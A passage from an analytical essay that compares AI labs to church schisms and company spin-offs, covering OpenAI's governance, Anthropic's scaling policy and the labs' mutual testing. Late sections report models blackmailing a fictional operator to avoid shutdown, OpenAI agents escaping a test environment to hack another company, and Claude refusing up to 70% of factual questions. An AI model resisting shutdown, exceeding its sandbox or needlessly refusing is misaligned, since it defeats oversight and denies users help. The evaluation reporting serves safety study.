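r = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 log t)

and after a schism it is

r = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 log t)

| Years since the event | After a founding or merger | After a schism | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
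| 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |

These levels are low because the formulas set the size and federation terms to zero. Membership is in thousands and the logarithm of one is zero, so the table describes a denomination that has 1,000 members and is outside the liberal federation. For a denomination with a million members, every rate is about twenty times higher, and the yearly chance of a schism would be about 4% one year after a merger and 0.8% one year after a schism. The ratio between these rates is the same for both denominations, so the ratios are more informative than the levels.

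Sutton and Chaves think a founding or merger makes some people resent losing local control, while a schism separates the opponents and leaves each side more united. Both effects fade within about twenty years. They take this as a sign that the generation that lived through the change does not pass its resentment on to the next.

The evidence for mergers is weaker than the combined formula suggests. When Sutton and Chaves estimated the effect of mergers separately, the coefficients had the wrong signs, with fewer schisms just after a merger and more later. The estimates were too imprecise to distinguish mergers from foundings, so they combined the two. The early peak could therefore come largely from new denominations.

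The OPC's second split fits the model poorly. Sutton and Chaves grouped denominations born in a schism with the parents they had left, because they thought a schism calms both. For a church of 5,000 members outside the liberal federation, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 1,250 of another schism in the year after the first, yet the OPC split again almost at once. One exception proves little about an average, but a new splinter's rules and leadership are still unsettled, so it may have more in common with other new denominations than with its parent.

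The statistics also don't test what happened in 1936, when the General Assembly tried to make ministers obey an order, because the model has no measure of such attempts. It does include changes in the number and centralization of denominational offices, which had no effect. The argument that enforcement causes schisms therefore rests on histories like Machen's. George (2022), in *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery*, compared four denominations and found that slavery split those whose leaders lacked the power to repress abolitionists. Asserting authority may therefore not cause a schism when leaders have enough power. In 1936 the old church could take away ministers' posts and congregations' buildings, which may be why so few people followed Machen out.

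### Keeping the family name

All 68 breakaway groups stayed in the same denominational family, so groups that left Methodist churches, for example, remained Methodist. Most of the laser founders likewise stayed with their employer's type of laser. But the family name is a loose measure of resemblance. The OPC and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) are both Presbyterian and both have elders, presbyteries and a General Assembly, but they disagree about the Bible, ordination and marriage.

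Sutton and Chaves measured when denominations split but did not track whether their doctrines later converged. Their records follow each splinter through its own later schisms and mergers, but the only yearly information bearing on what it taught is whether it belonged to a federation. Mergers are the closest thing to convergence in the data. In 51 cases, a denomination disappeared before having a schism, nearly always by merging with another, but Sutton and Chaves do not report how many of these were splinters rejoining their parents.

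## DeepMind to OpenAI: a rival founded on openness and non-profit control

OpenAI turned eleven in December 2026. It is the oldest splinter lab, so it has had the most time to become like its parent, DeepMind, but almost none of its founders had worked there.

OpenAI (2015) listed nine founding members and two co-chairs, Altman and Musk. None of the eleven had left a job at DeepMind to join. Sutskever, the research director, came from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group in California, then separate from DeepMind. Andrej Karpathy had interned at both as a student. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, and the others came mostly from universities and other technology companies. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it.

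Klepper's rule for chip firms treats the last employer of the first-listed founder as the parent. OpenAI's announcement names Sutskever first, so the rule would make OpenAI a spin-off of Google. If it had named Altman first, the parent would be Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran. The rule doesn't work well for a group from so many places. OpenAI wasn't a schism either, since DeepMind did not divide and nobody had lost an argument inside it. The closest religious equivalent is a new denomination started by outsiders who distrust the largest existing one.

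OpenAI did not mention Google or DeepMind in its announcement. The motive is clearer in emails later released through Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

In 2015, OpenAI set itself apart from a lab inside Google by promising to be a non-profit, to operate without needing to earn a financial return, and to encourage its researchers to publish. In 2018, it also promised to help a safety-minded rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence.

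### Non-profit control

At first the non-profit employed the researchers directly. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the non-profit, that could pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion in total by October 2025, according to The Decoder. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

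In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business in return for shares. It dropped this idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a revised plan in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes a special class of share that would let the Foundation control the board even after selling its 26% stake.

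OpenAI has therefore kept this promise in law. Critics doubt that the control means much, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the company. The second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California. The other nine must serve both the charitable mission and the company's investors.

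The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. If the company's value rises by $100 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake gains $26 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the Foundation will use its wealth for philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI risks. But the stake also gives the directors a reason to hesitate before blocking a profitable product.

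### Freedom from financial return

In 2015 donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which weakened its founding promise but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In 2023 OpenAI still described the cap as protection against the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, and shareholders now own ordinary stock.

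By the end of 2026 OpenAI needed a great deal of revenue. It expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, or 45 times what donors pledged in 2015. It had also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, while its annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion through November, almost 20% below an internal goal. In a December memo, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told staff that near-term revenue had replaced weekly users as the most important business metric. He asked them to plan six months ahead instead of two years, as OpenAI prepared to go public in 2027. He also urged them to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's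 free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

OpenAI's official mission statement changed as well. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlights the removal of the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the deletion to the 2024 version, which also dropped a line about financial return that was no longer true. The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence of a reduced commitment to safety than it seems, because the new wording matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which lists its safety commitments in a separate section.

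The word "safely" is also missing from the current version of the founding announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out, including the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website ends that sentence at "as possible".

### Publication

OpenAI said in 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported that the lab would make any advances public, which was more than OpenAI had promised. But in January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI did not publish the exchange until 2024, so people who joined or praised the lab for its openness in the early years could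 not have known about it.

By April 2018, OpenAI had said publicly in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It was still sharing a lot, and Clark (2018), testifying to Congress on its behalf, listed new algorithms and their code among its contributions.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Nine months later it released the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service. With GPT-4, in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing safety and also competition, which the Charter had not mentioned as a reason for publishing less.

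Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the fear about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", yet OpenAI does not release the weights of its best models. It released two smaller open-weight models in August 2025. Its agreement with Microsoft that October allows it to release more such models if they meet capability and safety standards, according to Converge Digest.

### Helping a rival

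OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a promise unusual for any company, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In 2023 OpenAI still cited this clause as one of its safeguards.

Altman's five principles of April 2026 include no such promise. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June OpenAI (2026) said that these principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website then, with the clause intact, and OpenAI had not publicly invoked or withdrawn the clause.

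The clause would have been hard to enforce in any case, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. A lab that believes it is the most careful developer will rarely decide that another qualifies. Still, this promise did more than any other to set OpenAI apart from an ordinary competitor, and OpenAI's new principles omit it.

### The cost of computing and the critics

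OpenAI's main explanation for these changes is the cost of computing. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, its lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm and large investors to build and run its models, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The need for capital also drove the 2025 restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that the right to issue ordinary shares was widely considered critical to raising the billions OpenAI needed for models and data centres. In November 2026 Taylor still complained of a "shortage of compute" and insisted that OpenAI was "not just in it for the profits", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

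Musk accuses Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". A jury rejected his case in May 2026, but only because he had sued too late, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk, who by then owned a competitor, said he would appeal.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a more awkward critic for OpenAI because he approved its restructuring. He said at the time that he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). About a year later he sued OpenAI, after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety",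 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The cost of computing is a good explanation for why OpenAI sought investors, since $1 billion in donations could not have paid for what it later built. But OpenAI faced that cost only because it chose to compete at the frontier. It argued in the Charter that a lab confined to policy and safety advocacy would have too little influence, so it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Someone who accepts that argument will probably see the later changes as necessary for the mission, while someone who rejects it will see a lab that gave up its promises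 in order to grow.

OpenAI could also have avoided some of the changes at little cost. It could have put more independent directors on the Foundation's board in 2025, or in 2026 repeated its promise to help a rival, without buying fewer chips. The price of computing alone therefore doesn't explain why it didn't, though investors might have objected to either step.

### DeepMind changed too

OpenAI's parent was changing during the same years. The table compares the two labs near OpenAI's founding and at the end of 2026.

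| Dimension | OpenAI, 2015–16 | DeepMind, 2015–16 | OpenAI, end of 2026 | Google DeepMind, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and products | Research, much of it on games; nothing for sale | Research, much of it on games; some work for Google | ChatGPT and business services; best models closed | Gemini, sold through Google; best models closed |
| Ownership and funding | Non-profit with donors | Owned and funded by Google | Company under a non-profit's control, with outside investors | Owned and funded by Google |
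| Safety commitments | General promises | An ethics board, which Google had agreed to | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| Staff and culture | Small research group that published | Larger research group that published | Large company with revenue as its main business metric | Merged with Google Brain; builds Google's main AI products |

DeepMind and OpenAI both began by training programs through trial and error, often on games, but their work then diverged. OpenAI started selling access to language models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022, while DeepMind was best known for scientific work such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the combined lab built Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. The two labs' products converged mainly because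 the parent, DeepMind, followed its splinter, OpenAI, into a business that neither had been in at the start.

DeepMind has become more secretive too. In 2015 and 2016 it published its best-known results in *Nature*. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months to protect its competitive position. Both labs now offer smaller models for download and keep their strongest ones closed, which is a bigger change for OpenAI because it had emphasized its openness more.

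OpenAI went from relying on donations to having outside shareholders and plans for a stock-market listing, while DeepMind stayed inside Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind that non-profits use, and that Google had refused. A non-profit still appoints OpenAI's directors, who can dismiss Altman, while Hassabis answers to Google's management.

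OpenAI and DeepMind were never clearly divided over safety. In 2017 researchers from both labs published a joint paper on training AI systems from human judgements, a method that later helped make ChatGPT possible. OpenAI issued its safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind issued its own in May 2024. The labs' written commitments therefore look more alike now than in 2018, when only OpenAI had promised to help a rival, though this doesn't prove that the labs act alike.

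The evidence on staff and culture is mostly anecdotal. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent researcher, left Google Brain for OpenAI in 2016, returned to Google the next year and joined DeepMind in 2022 after working at Apple. If many careers looked like his, the two labs were hiring from the same small group of people, which would explain some of their resemblance.

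## OpenAI to Anthropic: a split over safety between two competitors

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, so Anthropic is a spin-off in the same sense as Fairchild or Intel. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. His sister Daniela had run safety and policy there, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Four of the seven had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters.

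When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Less than six years later, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. It had taken in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

### Why the founders left

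Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to develop AI carefully, and that leaving to try it was more productive than arguing with someone else's vision from the inside. He denied the popular explanations that they had objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or to selling AI at all. He had helped commercialize GPT-3 himself.

The journalist Karen Hao gives the Microsoft deal a larger role in the split. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she writes that Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the deal and to what he saw as a habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. In her account, he considered this immoral and a possible danger to humanity, since he thought AI might devastate civilization and Altman took that possibility less seriously. Her account and Amodei's denial can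 both be true, because he could have accepted the deal and still resented how it was made.

Rivalry is the third explanation, and it fits the quarrels over power and credit that Mint described in its history of the feud. The two chief executives have since been openly rude about each other. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's public statements "mendacious" and "safety theater" in a staff memo that leaked in March 2026. Altman had recently called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "clearly dishonest". By then the companies were competing for the same customers, so these insults are poor evidence of what anyone felt in 2020.

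Anthropic's founders had pushed to build larger models at OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the common explanation that they left because it was scaling up too fast. Elsewhere in her book, Hao reports that Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible and insisted on using all ten thousand of the chips Microsoft was about to supply, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build quickly and release slowly, which would give it time to study a dangerous model before anyone else had one. Altman agreed with him, so their split wasn't over whether to build larger models.

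### Which disagreements evidence could settle

One way to sort these disputes, based on Klepper and Thompson's model of spin-offs, is by whether new evidence could bring the two sides together. Some have already gone away. In 2020 it was unclear whether a lab could pay for frontier research without a large commercial business. Anthropic tried to do mostly research for two years, then launched Claude as a product in March 2023, and nobody at either company now argues that grants would be enough. How much harm releasing early models would do was also a factual question. Altman now calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced, and Anthropic sells models far more capable than GPT-2.

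The chance of a catastrophe is also a factual matter, but the evidence on it is weak, for the same reason that an engineer learns little about a once-in-a-thousand-years fault from ten quiet years. Near misses add a little evidence. Anthropic warns investors in its share-offering filing that its models have already taken harmful actions that no user directed, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. Each side can still read such incidents as proof of danger or as proof that people catch problems in time.

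Disputes over trust are even harder to resolve. Whether Altman misled his colleagues about Microsoft has a factual answer, but people learn little more about a leader's private conduct after leaving a company, and they interpret what they do learn through their existing beliefs. Evidence cannot settle how much revenue a company should give up for a small reduction in risk, or who should have the last word over a powerful technology. If the model is right, the two companies should have become more alike in what they build and how they pay for it, but continued to disagree about risk and authority. The first half of that prediction has held up well.

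### Five years on

| Dimension | OpenAI, 2021 | Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI, end of 2026 | Anthropic, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and products | Sold access to GPT-3 | Research on language models; nothing for sale | ChatGPT, coding tools and business services; best models closed | Claude, coding tools and business services; best models closed |
| Ownership and funding | Capped-profit company under a non-profit; $1 billion from Microsoft | Public benefit corporation; $124 million from private investors | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit; plans to list in 2027 | Public benefit corporation with a trust that elects most directors; listed |
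| Safety commitments | Charter, with a promise to help a careful rival | A stated aim of making AI easier to understand and control | Safety framework that allows for rivals' conduct | Safety framework with no promise to pause alone |
| Staff and culture | Research lab that had begun to sell | Research group, with about 40 people by April 2022 | Large company with revenue as its main business metric | About 5,300 employees; commercial company with a large safety research effort |

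Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) reports Anthropic's first funding round and early headcount, and the share-offering filing reports its latest headcount.

Nearly all the change in products came from Anthropic, which had nothing to sell in 2021, when OpenAI already had paying customers for GPT-3. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI was still taking in about three times as much as Anthropic, according to Goldman, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion that autumn. The comparison is rough because the two companies calculate such figures differently. They also still differ in how they sell. OpenAI earns money from advertising in ChatGPT, while Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement, which annoyed Altman, made fun of the idea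 of ads in a chatbot.

Their finances have come to look alike too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter based on a leaked financial statement, put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns a large part of OpenAI. Anthropic's biggest suppliers include two of its investors, Amazon and Google. A sceptical Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google $114.5 billion and Amazon $110 billion, and must pay most of this whether or not it uses the computers. Barron's, in the article that Mint carried, put all of Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade.

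Anthropic is in better financial health than OpenAI. It lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, but made an operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss for the half-year was much larger, at $80.7 billion, mostly because it had raised money through notes that convert into shares and accounting rules required it to record a loss as the shares rose in value. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it. In November it raised more by selling shares in an offering worth $81.3 billion in total, which CBS News called a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

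A company with that much cash could afford to delay a product for some months. But the long contracts make a delay harder, because a lab that stopped selling would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic also told investors that many of its customers can leave at any time.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, and OpenAI became one in October 2025, which brought the parent's legal form closer to the splinter's. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a wire story, quotes experts who think this status leaves the directors wide freedom to decide what benefits humanity and how to measure it.

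Each company also has an outside body with power over the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for its share sale. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. At OpenAI, the non-profit Foundation appoints all the directors, but it owns about a quarter of the company, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The trust therefore has fewer seats to fill than the Foundation and less reason to want a high share price. Paul Christiano, now a director of the Foundation, was one of the trust's first trustees.

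Anthropic started without the trust and announced it in 2023, after it had begun selling Claude. In 2026 it added an arrangement to balance the trust's power. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote it. The share keeps these votes until some time after fewer than three founders remain.

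It is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost confidence in the founders. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the outcome would depend on whose side the staff took, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. Anthropic's founders believed they had seen the problems an unaccountable leader could cause, so they gave an independent trust the power to appoint directors. They then protected their own position from shareholders, and perhaps from the trust as well.

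### The promise to pause

The sharpest difference between the companies used to be Anthropic's promise to pause if its ability to build more powerful models got ahead of its ability to protect them. Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier lab. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and set out the protections each level required. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed three months later. The table compares when each company said it would stop and what it said about competitors.

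| Document | When the company would stop | What it allowed for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if it lacked the required protections | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| OpenAI, first version, December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" | Nothing |
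| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Restrict release, and if necessary pause training, until protections were ready | Possibly weaker protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | No release at "high" without safeguards; halt development at "critical" until it had set a standard for them | Possibly weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
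| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone | Delay only if Anthropic had a significant lead |

Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company had no reliable way to prevent that. Under the first version of the policy, it would have had to stop training more powerful models until it had one. Under version 3.0, it could continue if a competitor had a model about as capable, because Anthropic would then not have a significant lead. It would have to explain the danger publicly in one of its regular Risk Reports, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap would list improvements it hoped to make but had not committed to. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported the condition about a significant lead.

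Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave no clear answer, and that a single company could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic did promise in the new version to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

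Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. They argue that Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that it would have competitors, and that the promise protected nobody if their progress cancels it. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he worried about danger rising gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter, traces the weakening back to version 2.0, which replaced several measurable limits with more general descriptions. Within a week SaferAI, an organization that grades labs on risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, and a year later it cut the score to 1.7. These cuts responded to what Anthropic had removed from the text, which makes them better evidence than the newsletter's other point, that every step came at a higher valuation.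 Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that any change would have followed an increase, so the timing proves little.

In 2023 Anthropic's exception for competitors applied only in an emergency. By 2025 both companies had reserved the right, in similar terms, to lower their standards if another developer did so first, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Their written commitments had become more alike. Anthropic had once had the firmer commitment on halting development, but on paper OpenAI's rule about halting at the critical level was now firmer than anything in Anthropic's version 3.0. Each company still interprets its own commitments, and neither has let an outsider decide when a threshold has been crossed.

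Anthropic's more recent statements are hard to reconcile. On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, and said Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet Zvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Investors who bought shares that week could have relied on either statement, but the filing carries legal liability and the speech hardly any, which is a reason to give the filing more weight.

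Anthropic has held back products even when no binding promise required it to. In April 2026 it restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. But Anthropic had already trained the model, and the restriction delayed only its wider sale.

### The Pentagon

Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the wire service that a public benefit company is really tested when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic had faced such a test in February and March 2026, within days of giving up its pledge to pause, and this time it held its position.

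The US military wanted to use Claude without the limits Anthropic had asked for, which would have barred mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of its contracts. These events prompted Amodei's angry memo.

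The companies were closer on the principle than the memo suggests. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic, for its part, was willing to work for the military. During the dispute, American forces were choosing and ranking targets in Iran with a targeting system that included Claude, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman summarizes. OpenAI had banned all military uses until 2024. Their disagreement in 2026 was over how far to trust the government to follow its own laws and policies, and whether to give up a customer who would not accept a contractual limit.

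According to Financial Express, Anthropic reported in its filing that an August ruling went largely in its favour and that an appeals court upheld a separate designation in September. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that Hegseth acted under two different supply-chain laws, which may explain why the courts reached different results.

It is uncertain how much the stand hurt Anthropic, which lost government business and made a powerful enemy. But its annualized revenue had grown by 36% in the two weeks before Goldman's article, to more than $19 billion, mostly from other customers. Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and keep growing like that, so it did not yet have to choose between its principles and its survival. Keeping the pledge to pause would have hurt it far more, because it would have had to stop building its next model while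 its competitors built theirs.

### What each company wants its model to be

Both companies publish a long document describing how their models should behave. The central idea of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, is a chain of command in which the model should follow OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that built a product on it, then those of the user. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. A larger share of it explains reasons, because Anthropic hopes this will help Claude work out the right action in situations that no rule covers.

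The documents differ most on what a model should do when its maker is wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may act as a conscientious objector and refuse a request from Anthropic itself. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI found this "actually a bit terrifying", in an exchange that Zvi collected. He wanted a tool, meaning one that might argue with people or refuse because of law or company policy, but would not refuse on its own judgement. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, worried that a model trained to think of itself as a tool might generalize from that in unexpected ways.

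In practice the gap is narrower. Claude may object, but in the constitution Anthropic also asks it not to deceive its overseers or resist being corrected or shut down, and to put this above its other values for now. OpenAI's models refuse plenty of requests. Sasha Gusev, who took part in the exchange, had found in a small experiment that OpenAI's model also had clear preferences but was better at hiding them. Still, this disagreement has grown since the split. Neither company had a document of this kind in 2021, and the two have since written down different answers. A customer asking for help with a spreadsheet would rarely notice the difference, but it might matter a great deal if the models start to run much of the companies that make them.

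### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025 the two companies tested each other's models, all of which were already on sale, and in August both published *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Goldman wrote that the companies had evaluated each other's models before release, but that was not the case in this exercise.

Each company used its own tests and switched off some of the external safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. Anthropic put OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in invented situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with crimes, sabotage oversight or act to preserve themselves. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would obey the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether users could trick them into breaking their rules, how often they made up facts, and whether they would scheme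 to reach a goal.

Anthropic found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down, if the scenario included a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity.

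OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions and keeping confidential ones secret, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more wrong.

On misuse, o3 differed more from GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, than from Claude, which doesn't fit the idea that a safer company makes safer models across the board. Caution about facts does seem to be a trait that Anthropic's models share. But the tests came from competitors who knew their own models best, and a model may do well on a test because its maker had trained it against similar ones. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. The exercise was also a first attempt, on models that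 both companies have since replaced.

The companies did this while relations were bad. Weeks before they published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. It said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### Who hires from whom

The most quoted figure on staff moves comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, according to Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025).

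SignalFire uses software to count job moves from public career profiles like those on LinkedIn. Profiles can be out of date or vague about what somebody does, and people at secretive labs may not have one. The figure also depends on whether "likely" compares the number of moves in each direction or the share of each lab's engineers who move. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 engineers and Anthropic 400, and in one year 40 move to Anthropic and 5 move the other way. There are eight moves to Anthropic for every one to OpenAI. But 4% of OpenAI's engineers have moved, compared with 1.25% of Anthropic's, so an engineer at OpenAI is only about three times as likely to move. It is unclear from Nolan's article which of the two SignalFire calculated.

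SignalFire invests in technology start-ups and advertises its data as a way to find staff for them, so it benefits from striking findings about the hiring market. This is no reason to think it invented the ratio, but an independent researcher would have had to publish more detail on how the ratio was calculated.

Even if the ratio of eight to one were accurate, it wouldn't show why people moved. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of future, more powerful AI, left for Anthropic in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others may have wanted shares in a company whose value was rising faster, or a better coding model to work on. Because their motives are unclear, so is the effect on the two companies' cultures. A steady flow of OpenAI engineers could bring OpenAI's habits to Anthropic. But if the people who moved were mostly those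 who cared most about safety, they would help keep the two companies different, much as adults who switch to a strict church help to keep it strict. Hao reports some of this second effect in 2021 and 2022, when new recruits from the AI safety movement joined Anthropic, while others refilled the safety teams at OpenAI.

### Whether Anthropic became what its founders left

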